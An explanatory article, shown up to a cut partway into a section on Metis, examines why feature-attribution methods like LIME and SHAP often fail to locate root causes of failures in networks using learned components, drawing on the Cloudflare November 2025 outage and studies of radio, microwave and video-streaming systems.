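# Explainability limits and the tracing of failure causes in AI-driven networks

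## Learned components in networks, and what counts as the cause of a failure

A learned component of a communication network is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Such components now choose the quality of streamed video, set the speed at which servers send data, divide radio capacity among phones, forecast congestion and score web requests for signs of automation. When the service gets worse, operators have to find out why. A learned component makes that harder because its behaviour depends on many numerical weights that no engineer can read as instructions.

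The research field of explainable AI tries to make up for this with methods that explain, in terms a person can follow, why a model gave a particular output. Fault management, a much older branch of network engineering, aims to find what broke a service and keep it from breaking again. When a learned component is involved, explainable AI often does not provide what fault management needs, partly because of what people mean by a cause.

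### The components and what they do

Many learned components are controllers, which repeatedly observe the network and set something in response. *PLUME* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) works with several. In adaptive bitrate streaming, the service cuts a video into short chunks and encodes each one in advance at several bitrates, and the controller picks which version of the next chunk the player fetches. In congestion control, the controller decides how fast a sender may transmit over a path it shares with other senders. Engineers train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. For video, the reward goes up with picture quality and down with stalls and jumps between quality levels.

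The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and software that connect phones to an operator's network. Learned control in the RAN often takes the form of an xApp, a program that runs on the near-real-time controller of an Open RAN network and frequently comes from a third party. In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) built a test network in which one xApp forecasts a device's download throughput and another explains each forecast.

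Forecasters are a large, separate class of learned components. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict key performance indicators (KPIs), the quantities operators routinely measure to judge a network. Such a model takes a window of past measurements and returns a present or future value, sometimes with a probability distribution around it. Failure prediction is the related task of predicting that a fault will occur. A forecaster does not change network settings itself, but other software acts on its output. For example, a predicted drop in a cell's throughput can lead to a new antenna tilt before any congestion has occurred. A wrong forecast can therefore disturb a network that was working properly.

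Other models classify traffic. Cloudflare, whose machines sit between websites and their visitors to speed up delivery and block attackers, gives requests a bot score that estimates whether a person or a program sent them. Its customers use the score to decide which bots may access their sites, as its chief executive explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a post-mortem of the company's worst outage in six years.

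These components work at very different speeds:

| Component | Typical inputs | Output | Timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive bitrate streaming | Buffer level, recent download speeds | Bitrate of the next chunk | Once per chunk, every few seconds |
| Congestion control | Round-trip time, packet loss | Sending rate | About once per round trip |
| RAN control | Throughput, block errors, signal quality | Shares of radio capacity, steering of traffic | Roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds |
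| KPI and failure prediction | Past counters and KPIs | A forecast value or a fault warning | Milliseconds to hours ahead |
| Traffic and bot classification | Traits of a request or a flow | A label or a score | Every request or flow |

For controllers, Patel and colleagues give a formal description that becomes useful once something has gone wrong. At each step the controller sees a state *s* and draws an action *a* from its policy, π(*a* | *s*). The network then moves to a new state *s′* with probability

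P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *z′*)

where *z* stands for conditions that the controller does not set, such as the traffic of other users on the same link. Those conditions change by a law of their own, P(*z′* | *z*). A bitrate controller does not know the bandwidth of the viewer's link when it picks a chunk. The same state and the same choice can end in smooth playback on one occasion and in a stall on the next.

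An explanation of the policy covers how it chooses *a* given *s*. Whether the video stalled also depends on *z′*, which plays no part in that choice.

### Three questions after a failure

Suppose a video service drops to its lowest quality for every viewer in one city because a player update introduced a unit error and reports download speeds at an eighth of their true value. An engineer can ask why the controller picked such low bitrates, why viewers got a bad picture, and what has to change to prevent a recurrence. An explanation of the model would correctly attribute its choice to the low reported speeds, and any sensible controller would have done the same with those numbers. The picture was bad because the numbers were wrong. Rolling back the update fixes the problem, but the error can return with the next careless release unless somebody adds a test that compares the reported speed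 with the bytes that actually arrived.

An explanation here is an account of why a model gave an output. It usually refers to features, the individual input values that the model uses. The trigger is the event after which the failure began. The root cause is the earliest condition in the causal chain whose correction would have prevented the failure and can prevent its return. In the invented example, the trigger is the release of the update and the root cause is the missing test.

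The way researchers grade explanations shows how far apart these things are. A common measure is fidelity: how closely a surrogate model, a simple imitation that people can read, reproduces the outputs of the complex one. Basaran and Dressler define it in the neighbourhood of the current input as

R² = 1 − Σ(*f* − *g*)² / Σ(*f* − *f̄*)²

where *f* is the output of the forecasting model, *g* that of a linear surrogate and *f̄* the average of *f* over the sampled inputs. A value of 1 means that the surrogate matches the model perfectly. Both *f* and *g* are models, and the true throughput of the radio link does not enter the formula. An explanation can therefore reach perfect fidelity while the forecast is badly wrong and the measurements behind it are corrupt. It also costs time, which matters on a fast control loop: the explanation method that Basaran and Dressler favour raised the time per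 forecast from 5.3 to 8.1 milliseconds.

Fault management has its own terms for the other two questions. In the United States, communications providers must report large outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), listing the direct cause and the root cause separately. The FCC's *Network Outage Reporting System Information Sharing User Manual* (2022) illustrates the difference with a severed cable. The cut is the direct cause, which corresponds to the trigger. The root cause may be a lack of diversity, meaning that the traffic had no second route, and splicing the cable does not fix that.

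The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the Internet, published a similar set of terms in April 2026. In *Some Key Terms for Network Fault and Problem Management*, Davis, Farrel and colleagues describe an optical fibre that briefly loses its light. When the light returns, the services work again and their users have no further problem, but the operator still has one because nobody knows why the light failed. A technician then traces the loss to a microbend, a tiny kink in the fibre, and repairs it. Davis and colleagues hold that a problem remains even after this repair, until someone has understood how the microbend came about and put a remedy in place. They also allow one cause to point to another, so the same thing can be a cause from one perspective and a symptom from another.

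Sources disagree about whether a failure has a single root cause. The FCC's manual requires one primary cause per incident and allows up to two contributing factors. Google's *Example Postmortem*, an invented incident that serves as a template, has a field for "root causes" and lists a combination of exceptionally high load and a resource leak that was normally too small to notice. Neither would have brought the service down alone. The FCC's rule makes outages easier to count, but listing several causes seems more honest for repair because it shows engineers more than one place to intervene.

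Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of post-mortems from 2010 to 2017, also separates triggers from root causes. New program versions triggered 37% of the outages and new configurations another 31%, so about two thirds began with a change Google itself had pushed out. Among root causes, software faults were the most common at 41%, followed by failures of the development process at 20% and complex system behaviour at 17%. An engineer who knows that a release preceded an outage knows what to roll back, but can infer little about which of these categories the flaw belongs to, and the flaw may be much older than the release.

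### Where a failure can begin

A network can fail because a component's input data is wrong, even when the component itself works properly. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed the post-mortems of all major outages in a large cloud provider's wide-area network between 2019 and 2024. The most common root cause, behind more than a third of the outages, was an input to the central traffic controller that did not match the real state of the network. That controller is a conventional optimiser, not a learned component, but a learned one would depend on the same kind of input.

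The controller itself played little part in causing one of those outages. An update to the software that gathers link reports contained a race condition, a bug whose effect depends on which of several tasks finishes first. The software no longer waited for every router to answer, and the map it assembled lacked about a third of the available capacity. The controller checked that neither the whole map nor any region in it was empty, and this map passed. The controller then computed the best possible routes for a network smaller than the real one and could not fit all the traffic, which led to throttling and congestion.

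Krentsel and colleagues propose to catch such inputs by comparing them with the byte counters that routers keep at both ends of every link, which must agree with each other and with the reported traffic. Their system ran alongside the live network for four weeks, raised no false alarms, and caught the one incorrect input known to have occurred. One event is too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and the broader results come from simulation.

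Drift is a change, after training, in the data a model receives or in the relation between its inputs and the right output. It can happen without anything breaking. For example, a forecaster trained on last year's traffic gradually becomes less accurate as subscribers buy new phones, a stadium opens, or a popular application changes how it sends video. Mehrnia and colleagues list drift among the difficulties of running KPI predictors in live networks, and a separate body of methods exists for detecting it and tracing its effects.

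Some failures originate in the training objective. The designer of a bitrate controller must set a penalty for stalls relative to blurred pictures. If the penalty is too low, the controller will allow stalls that viewers hate and still score well by the designer's own measure. Averaging over sessions causes a related problem when hard conditions are rare. On Puffer, a live streaming research platform, Patel and colleagues found that slow connections made up less than 20% of the sessions recorded over eight months, and that only 4% of those had any stalls. A controller trained on such records learns mostly from easy conditions.

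Patel and colleagues tested this by drawing slow and fast sessions equally often during training. The controller did better on slow connections without doing worse overall. Their full method, with a new controller called Gelato, later cut stalls on Puffer by 75% compared with the strongest earlier system. Gelato's design was also new, so that reduction can't be attributed to the training data alone, but the controlled comparison also suggests that the data helped.

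A model can also learn a shortcut, a regularity that gives the right answers in the training data for the wrong reason. A classifier trained to recognise video traffic might learn the address range of the laboratory where researchers recorded the video samples. It would do very well on test data from the same recordings but fail on traffic from other networks.

A failure can also start in the software around the model, which collects the features, writes them to files, distributes the files, reserves memory and handles errors. A component that works well alone may still conflict with another controller that adjusts the same cell or link for a different purpose.

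These origins overlap. The map with the missing capacity was bad input data for the traffic controller, but it came from a bug in the surrounding software. Which of these an engineer records as the cause depends on how far back the investigation goes. The same difficulty was greater when a learned component in front of a large part of the Internet failed.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

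Cloudflare's bot-scoring model takes its features from a configuration file. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes with a database query and sends it to every machine in its network, so that the model can respond quickly when attackers change their methods.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the ClickHouse database system. Until then, a user who asked for a list of tables and columns saw only those in a database named "default". The data was stored in underlying tables in a second database, "r0", to which users already had implicit access. The change made this access explicit, as part of an effort to control each user's queries more finely. But the query behind the feature file asked for a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. Whoever wrote it had assumed it would return columns only from "default". After the change,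 it also returned columns from "r0", which added duplicate rows to the file.

The proxy, the software that handles customers' traffic, reserves memory for the features in advance and for that reason sets a limit of 200. The model used about 60, so the limit had looked generous. The bad file exceeded it. (Prince says that the file doubled in size, which would take 60 features only to about 120. Either the file held more rows than the model had features in use, or the duplication went well beyond a factor of two; his account leaves this open.)

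The effect depended on the version of the proxy, because Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old one, FL, to a new one, FL2. The code in FL2 assumed that the error caused by a file over the limit could not occur, so the program crashed and visitors to the affected sites saw error pages. FL kept running without errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, which customers' blocking rules treated as the sign of a bot. Sites with such rules blocked real people, while sites that did not use the score were unaffected. The FL failure did less damage, but an operator who watches only for crashes will miss this kind of failure.

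Prince puts the start of the failures at 11:20 in his text and at 11:28 in his timeline. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks from outside, saw them from about 11:30. An automated test triggered an alert at 11:31, and people were investigating a minute later.

Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept failing and recovering, which is rare for an internal error. Cloudflare was updating its database cluster gradually, and the query returned duplicates only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions, so every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one. The failure became steady once the cluster produced only bad files. In the meantime, Cloudflare's public status page had also gone down. The page runs entirely on other companies' infrastructure, so its failure suggested that an attacker was targeting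 both, but the timing was a coincidence. A botnet called Aisuru had also recently produced several large floods of hostile traffic, and engineers in the incident chat wondered whether this was another.

The engineers also misjudged where the fault was, because the earliest visible trouble was in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products rely on. For an hour and a half they tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, but it was failing because the proxy in front of it was failing. At 13:05 they routed Workers KV and the login service Access around the faulty proxy, which reduced the damage but did not reveal the source. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped creating and distributing new files and confirmed that an older file worked. By 14:30 a correct file had reached the whole network and most traffic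 was flowing again. A backlog of people trying to log in then overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour. All services were working normally at 17:06.

Identifying the file took about two hours from the start of the manual investigation. Replacing it took less than one.

Explaining the model's reasoning would not have revealed the cause of this failure. The proxy crashed on FL2, so there was no score to explain. FL produced a score of zero, but this came from a failure to generate scores properly and was not the model's assessment of the visitor. A feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to an output, could at best have shown that no feature made any difference. That would have given an engineer a useful reason to check the software around the model, but the attribution could not have led them to the database permissions. The failure passed through a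 query, a file and a memory limit, none of which is an input to the model.

Readers of the same post-mortem have identified different root causes. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Global Outage Traced to Internal Database Change* (2025) names a regression introduced by a routine database improvement. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* names the propagation of the configuration file, and ThousandEyes names the failure of the bot-management component. Prince never uses the phrase "root cause". He uses "trigger" instead, for the permission change in one place and for the file in another.

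The permission change fits the definition of a trigger. Undoing it would have prevented this outage, but Cloudflare wanted the change, and a later database change could have disrupted the query in the same way. The unfiltered query is a better candidate for the root cause. It predated the permission change, and filtering it by database name would have prevented the outage and kept the same duplicates from returning. Under a strict reading of the definition, the search for a root cause ends with the query.

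But a corrected query would not stop a feature file from growing too large in other ways. A check on the file before the proxies load it would cover those cases, and so would a proxy that keeps its last good file when a new one fails. The FCC's manual refers to preventing "the same or a similar problem", so which fault counts as the cause depends on how broadly "similar" is read. Cloudflare evidently took a broad view. The follow-up work that Prince lists begins with treating the company's own configuration files as warily as files from users, and it doesn't mention the query or the permissions. If the aim is fewer outages, there is a stronger case for calling the missing check the cause.

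A single outage does not show how common such causes are. The nearest thing to a count comes from one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) found that most of the pipeline's outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with running the pipeline across many machines. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) reports from that study that 30% of the failures were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. These figures describe one company's pipeline for processing data and training models, some years ago, and the proportions may well differ for a controller that reacts to live traffic every few milliseconds. Still, they make it unwise to begin an investigation by assuming that the model is at fault.

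## Why feature attributions can miss the cause

In Cloudflare's outage, there was no genuine model output to explain. In other failures, the learned component keeps running but returns an output that looks wrong, and an engineer wants to know which inputs led to it. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known feature attribution methods, can score the inputs of any model because they only need to run it and record its outputs. Even when these scores are correct, an engineer who relies on them may investigate the wrong part of the network.

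### How LIME and SHAP work

Ayoub, Musumeci and colleagues apply LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to point-to-point radio links in *On Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Failure Identification in Microwave Networks*. Their model takes 35 features of a link that has just been unavailable and picks one of six causes for the outage.

To explain one such decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input by changing the feature values, for example to slightly more received power or fewer seconds with errors. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs. It then gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original input, and fits a simple surrogate model to the recorded outputs. With a linear surrogate, the fit minimises

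Σ *w*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

where *z* is an altered copy, *w*(*z*) its weight, *f* the model and *g* the surrogate. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. A large positive coefficient for received power means that, for inputs close to this one, the model's output tends to rise with received power.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, builds on a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1952 for dividing a group's profit fairly among its members. Here the features are the members and the model's output is the profit. Imagine adding the features one at a time in some order and noting how much the output changes when each one arrives. A feature's score is its average change over all possible orders:

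φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

In this formula, φⱼ is the score of feature *j* and *n* is the number of features. The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *j*, including the empty set ∅, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 · 2 · 1. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present, and *S* ∪ {*j*} is *S* with *j* added. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *j*. The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no features present.

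With 35 features there are more than 34 billion sets, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the sum from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees. A harder problem is that inputs cannot be removed from a trained model, so SHAP has to substitute a value for each absent feature. It can use a fixed reference value, draw values from past data, or infer likely values from the features that are present. The reference values or data are called the baseline.

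### Two models that agree until a counter fails

Suppose two counters, *x*₁ and *x*₂, were always equal in the training data and averaged 0 after rescaling. One model computes *f* = 2·*x*₁ and another computes *g* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. They give the same output for every training example, and no test on similar data could tell them apart. When both counters read 3, both models output 6.

Two features can be ordered in two ways, and each order has a weight of one half. The table shows the four outputs used in the formula and the resulting scores.

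| Model | Absent features | *v*(∅) | *v*({1}) | *v*({2}) | *v*({1, 2}) | Scores (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 2·*x*₁ | Set to 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | (6, 0) |
| *g* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Set to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | (3, 3) |
| *f* = 2·*x*₁ | Inferred from present ones | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | (3, 3) |
| *g* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Inferred from present ones | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | (3, 3) |

In the third row, *x*₂ gets half the credit although *f* does not use it. If *x*₂ is 3, then *x*₁ must also be 3, so *x*₂ is enough to predict the output of *f*. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work which found that this version of SHAP can give large scores to completely irrelevant features.

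Now the counter behind *x*₂ fails and reads 0. Model *f* still outputs 6, but *g* drops to 3. An engineer with only the scores (3, 3) could not have known which model would be affected.

SHAP can distinguish the two models by setting absent features to 0, but it then has to run them with *x*₁ at 3 and *x*₂ at 0, a combination that never occurred in training. This is harmless for two simple formulas, but a neural network's output at such a point depends on arbitrary details of its training. LIME has the same problem. If it varies the counters independently, it correctly finds slopes of 2 and 0 for *f* and 1 and 1 for *g*, but only by using combinations that the monitored network had never produced.

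The scores after the failure are even more misleading. They are (3, 0) for *g* when *x*₁ is 3, *x*₂ is 0 and absent features are set to 0. The broken counter, *x*₂, scores 0 because its false reading happens to equal the baseline, and the healthy counter gets the full 3. If the engineer instead takes the baseline from an hour earlier, when both counters showed 3, the scores become (0, −3), attributing the whole drop to *x*₂.

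Both calculations are correct because they compare the output of 3 with different baseline outputs, 0 in one case and 6 in the other. For fault diagnosis, a baseline from a time when the network was healthy seems the better choice, though the engineer has to know when that was. Even then, the score only identifies the input that changed the output, not whether the counter, its cable or the software that collects its readings failed.

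### Correlated measurements and retrained models

Counters that always agree are an extreme case, but many network measurements are closely related. Ayoub and colleagues use features such as the number of seconds with errors, the number with severe errors, and the highest and lowest received power at each end of the link. Each appears three times, once for each consecutive 15-minute slot.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of features that carry the same information cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches how much a given model relies on each feature. A stable ranking stays the same when the model is retrained with a different random seed, and a complete one orders every pair of features without ties. If two features carry the same information, some training runs produce a model that relies more on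 the first, and others produce a model that relies more on the second. A ranking that always puts the same feature first is therefore wrong for some of these models.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%, which they consider an underestimate. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and its survey is not specific to networks, so the percentage may not apply to them. The paper's central argument doesn't depend on that figure, and readers can check the argument by hand.

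Their remedy is to retrain the model at least 25 times and average the SHAP scores, which brings reversals in the ranking below 1%. Features that carry the same information then receive equal scores. Averaging is a good way to find out what the data support, but it is less suited to investigating a failure, because only one of those models was running when the failure happened. Suppose half the retrained models compute 2·*x*₁ and the other half 2·*x*₂. The averaged scores are (3, 3). When the counter behind *x*₂ fails, the first half are unaffected and the second half output 0.

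*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also proves that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attribution fail, even for very simple functions. It proposes scoring whole groups of features instead. In the example above, the two counters would share a score of 6 under either model. That score is correct, and it may be all an engineer needs if both counters come from the same device, but it doesn't help the engineer decide whether a fault in *x*₂ alone would matter.

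Models trained on real network data also differ in which features they rely on. Ayoub and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees (93.6% accuracy), a random forest (93.0%) and a neural network (88.7%) on the same records, then ranked each model's features by SHAP. Only five features were in the top ten for all three models. The lowest power received at one end of the link ranked first for the boosted trees and tenth for the neural network. A threshold setting that ranked second for the neural network was not in the boosted trees' top ten.

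Ayoub and colleagues suggest that an operator could use such lists to choose the model whose features match those an expert would use. This is a sensible check before deployment. After a failure, the lists are a reason not to assume that one model's explanation applies to another, even when the two have almost the same accuracy.

### What a score leaves open about a changed input

Bilodeau and colleagues show that a high score for packet loss does not, in general, guarantee that less packet loss would have changed the model's output. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties,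 and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a path from the baseline to the input.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the engineer is asking about. It also requires a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the current value with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

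Suppose the engineer wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as that its output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. For any decision rule that uses only the attribution,

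specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already achieves equality. A rule with a sensitivity of 90% can have a specificity of at most 10%.

Even when a model has only one input, an attribution score can fail to show whether a small increase in that input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a bitrate controller reads only the buffer level. It chooses 5 megabits per second when the buffer holds 20 seconds of video, and its average choice over the baseline is 3. Completeness then requires the buffer level's score to be 2. The score is the same whether the controller would choose a higher or lower bitrate with a slightly fuller buffer, as long as its choices at very different buffer levels keep the average at 3.

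The theorem describes the worst case. It does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour the common attribution methods recover exactly, and for very small changes to the input, a model's slope at the current input is enough to describe its behaviour. The theorem also does not show that the models people train in practice are worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average behaviour. For a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution score disagreed with that of the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

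They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested the attributions on 20 examples per dataset. One task was to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and the other was to identify features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods that use the model's slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The results of Integrated Gradients also changed with the choice of baseline, and there was no way to know in advance which baseline would suit the task.

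Network counters are more like those tables than like images, which is mildly encouraging for LIME. However, the tables described wine, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone, so the results are weak evidence about network traffic.

A more direct remedy is to run the model again with altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%. The test would raise no false alarms and have a sensitivity above 90%. The runs would take less than two minutes at the 5.3 milliseconds per forecast that Basaran and Dressler measured for their throughput model. That is too slow for a control loop but acceptable in an investigation. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features,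 so an engineer with hundreds of KPIs first has to choose a few to test.

### Tests with planted bugs

Another way to test attributions is to break a model on purpose and check whether they reveal the fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), using image classifiers and more than a dozen attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. They introduced four kinds of bug, all with counterparts in networks: a shortcut in the training data, wrong training labels, lost model weights, and inputs unlike anything in training.

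To create the shortcut, the researchers placed every bird in the training pictures in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model then labelled pictures of empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers compared each attribution with a map of the areas that should be important, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The scores ranged from 0.78 for SHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, with LIME at 0.88.

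These scores are somewhat inflated because the map used to judge each method was based partly on how that method scored the background on its own. Against a stricter map that gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal, SHAP and LIME scored 0.58 and 0.59, and VarGrad fell to 0.075. The attributions did pick up the background, but how well they did so depends heavily on the measure used.

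The other bugs were harder to see in the attributions. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the attributions for a mislabelled picture closely resembled those from a model trained with the correct label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. When they reset the upper layers of a network to random values, several methods that modify how signals flow backwards through the network produced nearly the same maps as before. When they gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other subjects, many of the maps looked much like those from a model trained on clothing, although for most methods the pixel rankings were almost unrelated.

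Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Each participant saw pictures, predictions and attributions from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings under the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the background shortcut. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's attributions highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected the other defective models more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

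People can easily see that a poodle is not a beagle, but a network engineer usually can't tell by looking whether a forecast of 40 megabits per second is wrong, and might rely more on the attribution. The study doesn't show whether relying on it more would make the engineer's judgement better or worse.

In this experiment, the researchers knew which shortcut they had planted. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reuses the design to compare attribution methods, again with a known shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a later paper by Adebayo and others, examines the harder case of an unknown shortcut. It concludes that attributions can often confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects, but seem to struggle when the shortcut is unexpected.

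If a traffic classifier has learned a laboratory's address range, an engineer who suspects the addresses can check their attribution score and get a useful answer, but one who doesn't faces a long list of scores, many of them plausible. Decision trees that imitate the whole model have exposed some shortcuts of this kind, because they show its rules in a form engineers can read.

### What SHAP has contributed to fault diagnosis

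Attributions have still proved useful in network fault diagnosis, where engineers can combine them with other evidence. *Unraveling the root causes of faults in mobile communications* (Cilínio, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied slow downloads in 51 cells of a live 4G network over 28 days. An hour counted as a fault if a cell's average download speed per user fell below 7 megabits per second. A model learned to recognise these hours from 223 other indicators, and SHAP scored the indicators for each hour.

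The researchers then grouped hours with similar scores, assuming that faults with a common cause would have similar explanations. They found four groups, which contained all but 12 of the 7,455 faults. Two groups, with about 51% of the faults, had poor radio conditions, and the other two had too little capacity. One of the capacity groups also had many failed handovers, in which a phone fails to switch from one cell to another.

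Sorting thousands of bad hours into four groups saves a great deal of work. But the researchers named the causes by comparing the groups on six indicators that engineers at the operations centre considered important, not by using SHAP. SHAP scores also add up to the model's output, so they already contain its prediction, which makes the clean separation between faulty and normal hours less impressive.

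The engineers checked some of the results by hand. Cilínio and colleagues wanted to test the method in real time on a larger scale but could not get enough access to the network. They list remedies for each group, such as adjusting the antennas, but did not test whether these raise download speeds.

Ayoub and colleagues had unusually good data on causes. Two experts spent two weeks labelling 2,513 failures from a network of more than 10,000 links. The researchers used these labels to grade the classifier but did not grade the explanations in the same way. In one case, the model diagnosed deep fading, a temporary weakening of the signal, when the true cause was a poor choice of link settings. LIME showed that the same features supported both diagnoses. This helps to explain the confusion, but an operator could not have used it to tell which of the two had happened. The difference matters for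 repair, because a fading link can recover by itself with a slower, more robust transmission mode, while a person has to change wrong settings.

The same case shows how hard it is to compare methods. LIME gave high importance to two features that ranked low in the SHAP results for one or the other of these causes. Ayoub and colleagues infer that the case was unusual, but they compared a LIME explanation of one failure with a SHAP summary of many, so the difference could equally come from the methods.

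In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain a model that estimates the error rate of a proposed light path in an optical network before the operator sets it up. A language model turned the SHAP scores into plain text. Two experts judged 40 of these texts and rated 97.5% as correct, meaning faithful to the SHAP output. A text could therefore be rated correct even if the model and its SHAP explanation were both wrong about the fibre.

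Rezaei and colleagues also asked the language model for practical advice on reducing errors. Such advice assumes that changing an influential feature would change the physical error rate, but they did not test this on a network. They also told the model to look for interactions between features when a score contradicts engineering knowledge, although such a contradiction could simply mean that the estimate is wrong.

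### Influence on a forecast and influence on the network

The best evidence in favour of attributions comes from Papry, Spinnato and colleagues (2026), who acted on them. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* uses data from the operator Turkcell on rural and urban radio links. An existing model, GenTrap, uses a link's own counters and the records of nearby weather stations to forecast whether the link will fail within the next day. SHAP scores for weather and fixed site data were close to zero. Two counters, the number of seconds the link had been unavailable and the number of background errors, made up about 86% of the total importance.

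The researchers removed the weather and site data, along with the parts of the model that processed them, which cut the model from 13,400 adjustable parameters to 5,800. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of failures caught and has a maximum of 1. It rose from 0.90 to 0.94 for rural links and from 0.69 to 0.83 for urban ones. Either the smaller size or the removal of the weather data may have helped. The result on later data still shows that this kind of model can forecast failures well without the weather.

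Papry and colleagues also added and removed features in order of importance. With only the top two, the smaller model kept 96% of its F1 score in rural areas and 67% in urban ones, and without the most important feature the score fell to zero. These tests are good evidence that the attributions identify what the model uses. The attributions explain less about its mistakes, because the researchers computed them only for failures that the model had predicted correctly. That excluded false alarms, which made up more than 40% of GenTrap's urban warnings.

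Papry and colleagues go further and describe the two counters as key causes of link failures, citing earlier literature in support. But a link that was unavailable yesterday probably has an underlying fault that will also make it fail tomorrow. The count of unavailable seconds is a symptom of that fault, and changing it would not repair the link. The root cause might be a loose antenna or water in a cable, and neither is among the model's inputs.

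The low scores for weather can be misread in a similar way. Rain weakens signals at the high frequencies that many of these links use. If it also raises the error counters, a model that already has the counters gains little from the weather records, and SHAP will give rain a score near zero even if rain starts many of the failures. Telling whether a low score means that rain has little effect or that the counters already reflect its effect requires information about what affects what, which methods based on a causal graph of the network try to supply.

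The study also trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same links. For this model, SHAP gave weather a noticeable share of the importance. Papry and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's weaker design, and its F1 score was only 0.52 for rural links and 0.25 for urban ones. They may well be right about the model, but an operator deciding whether to shorten its links to protect against rain could draw opposite conclusions from the two models' SHAP scores. The operator would do better to compare the dates of the failures with the rainfall records.

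## Decision-tree and concept explanations of network controllers

A feature attribution explains one output at a time. Other methods use a surrogate model to imitate a controller's whole behaviour. The surrogate can be a decision tree, which chooses an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about features, or a weighted sum of concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer". An engineer's findings about the surrogate apply to the controller only where the two agree.

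### Metis: turning a controller into rules

Machine-learning researchers often explain a neural network by identifying what its neurons respond to. In *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that network operators mostly want to know which inputs lead to which settings. Their framework, Metis, converts a learned controller into a decision tree, because hand-written controllers already consist of rules about buffer levels, download speeds and similar inputs. The main test case is Pensieve, a controller trained by reinforcement learning to choose among six bitrates from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second.

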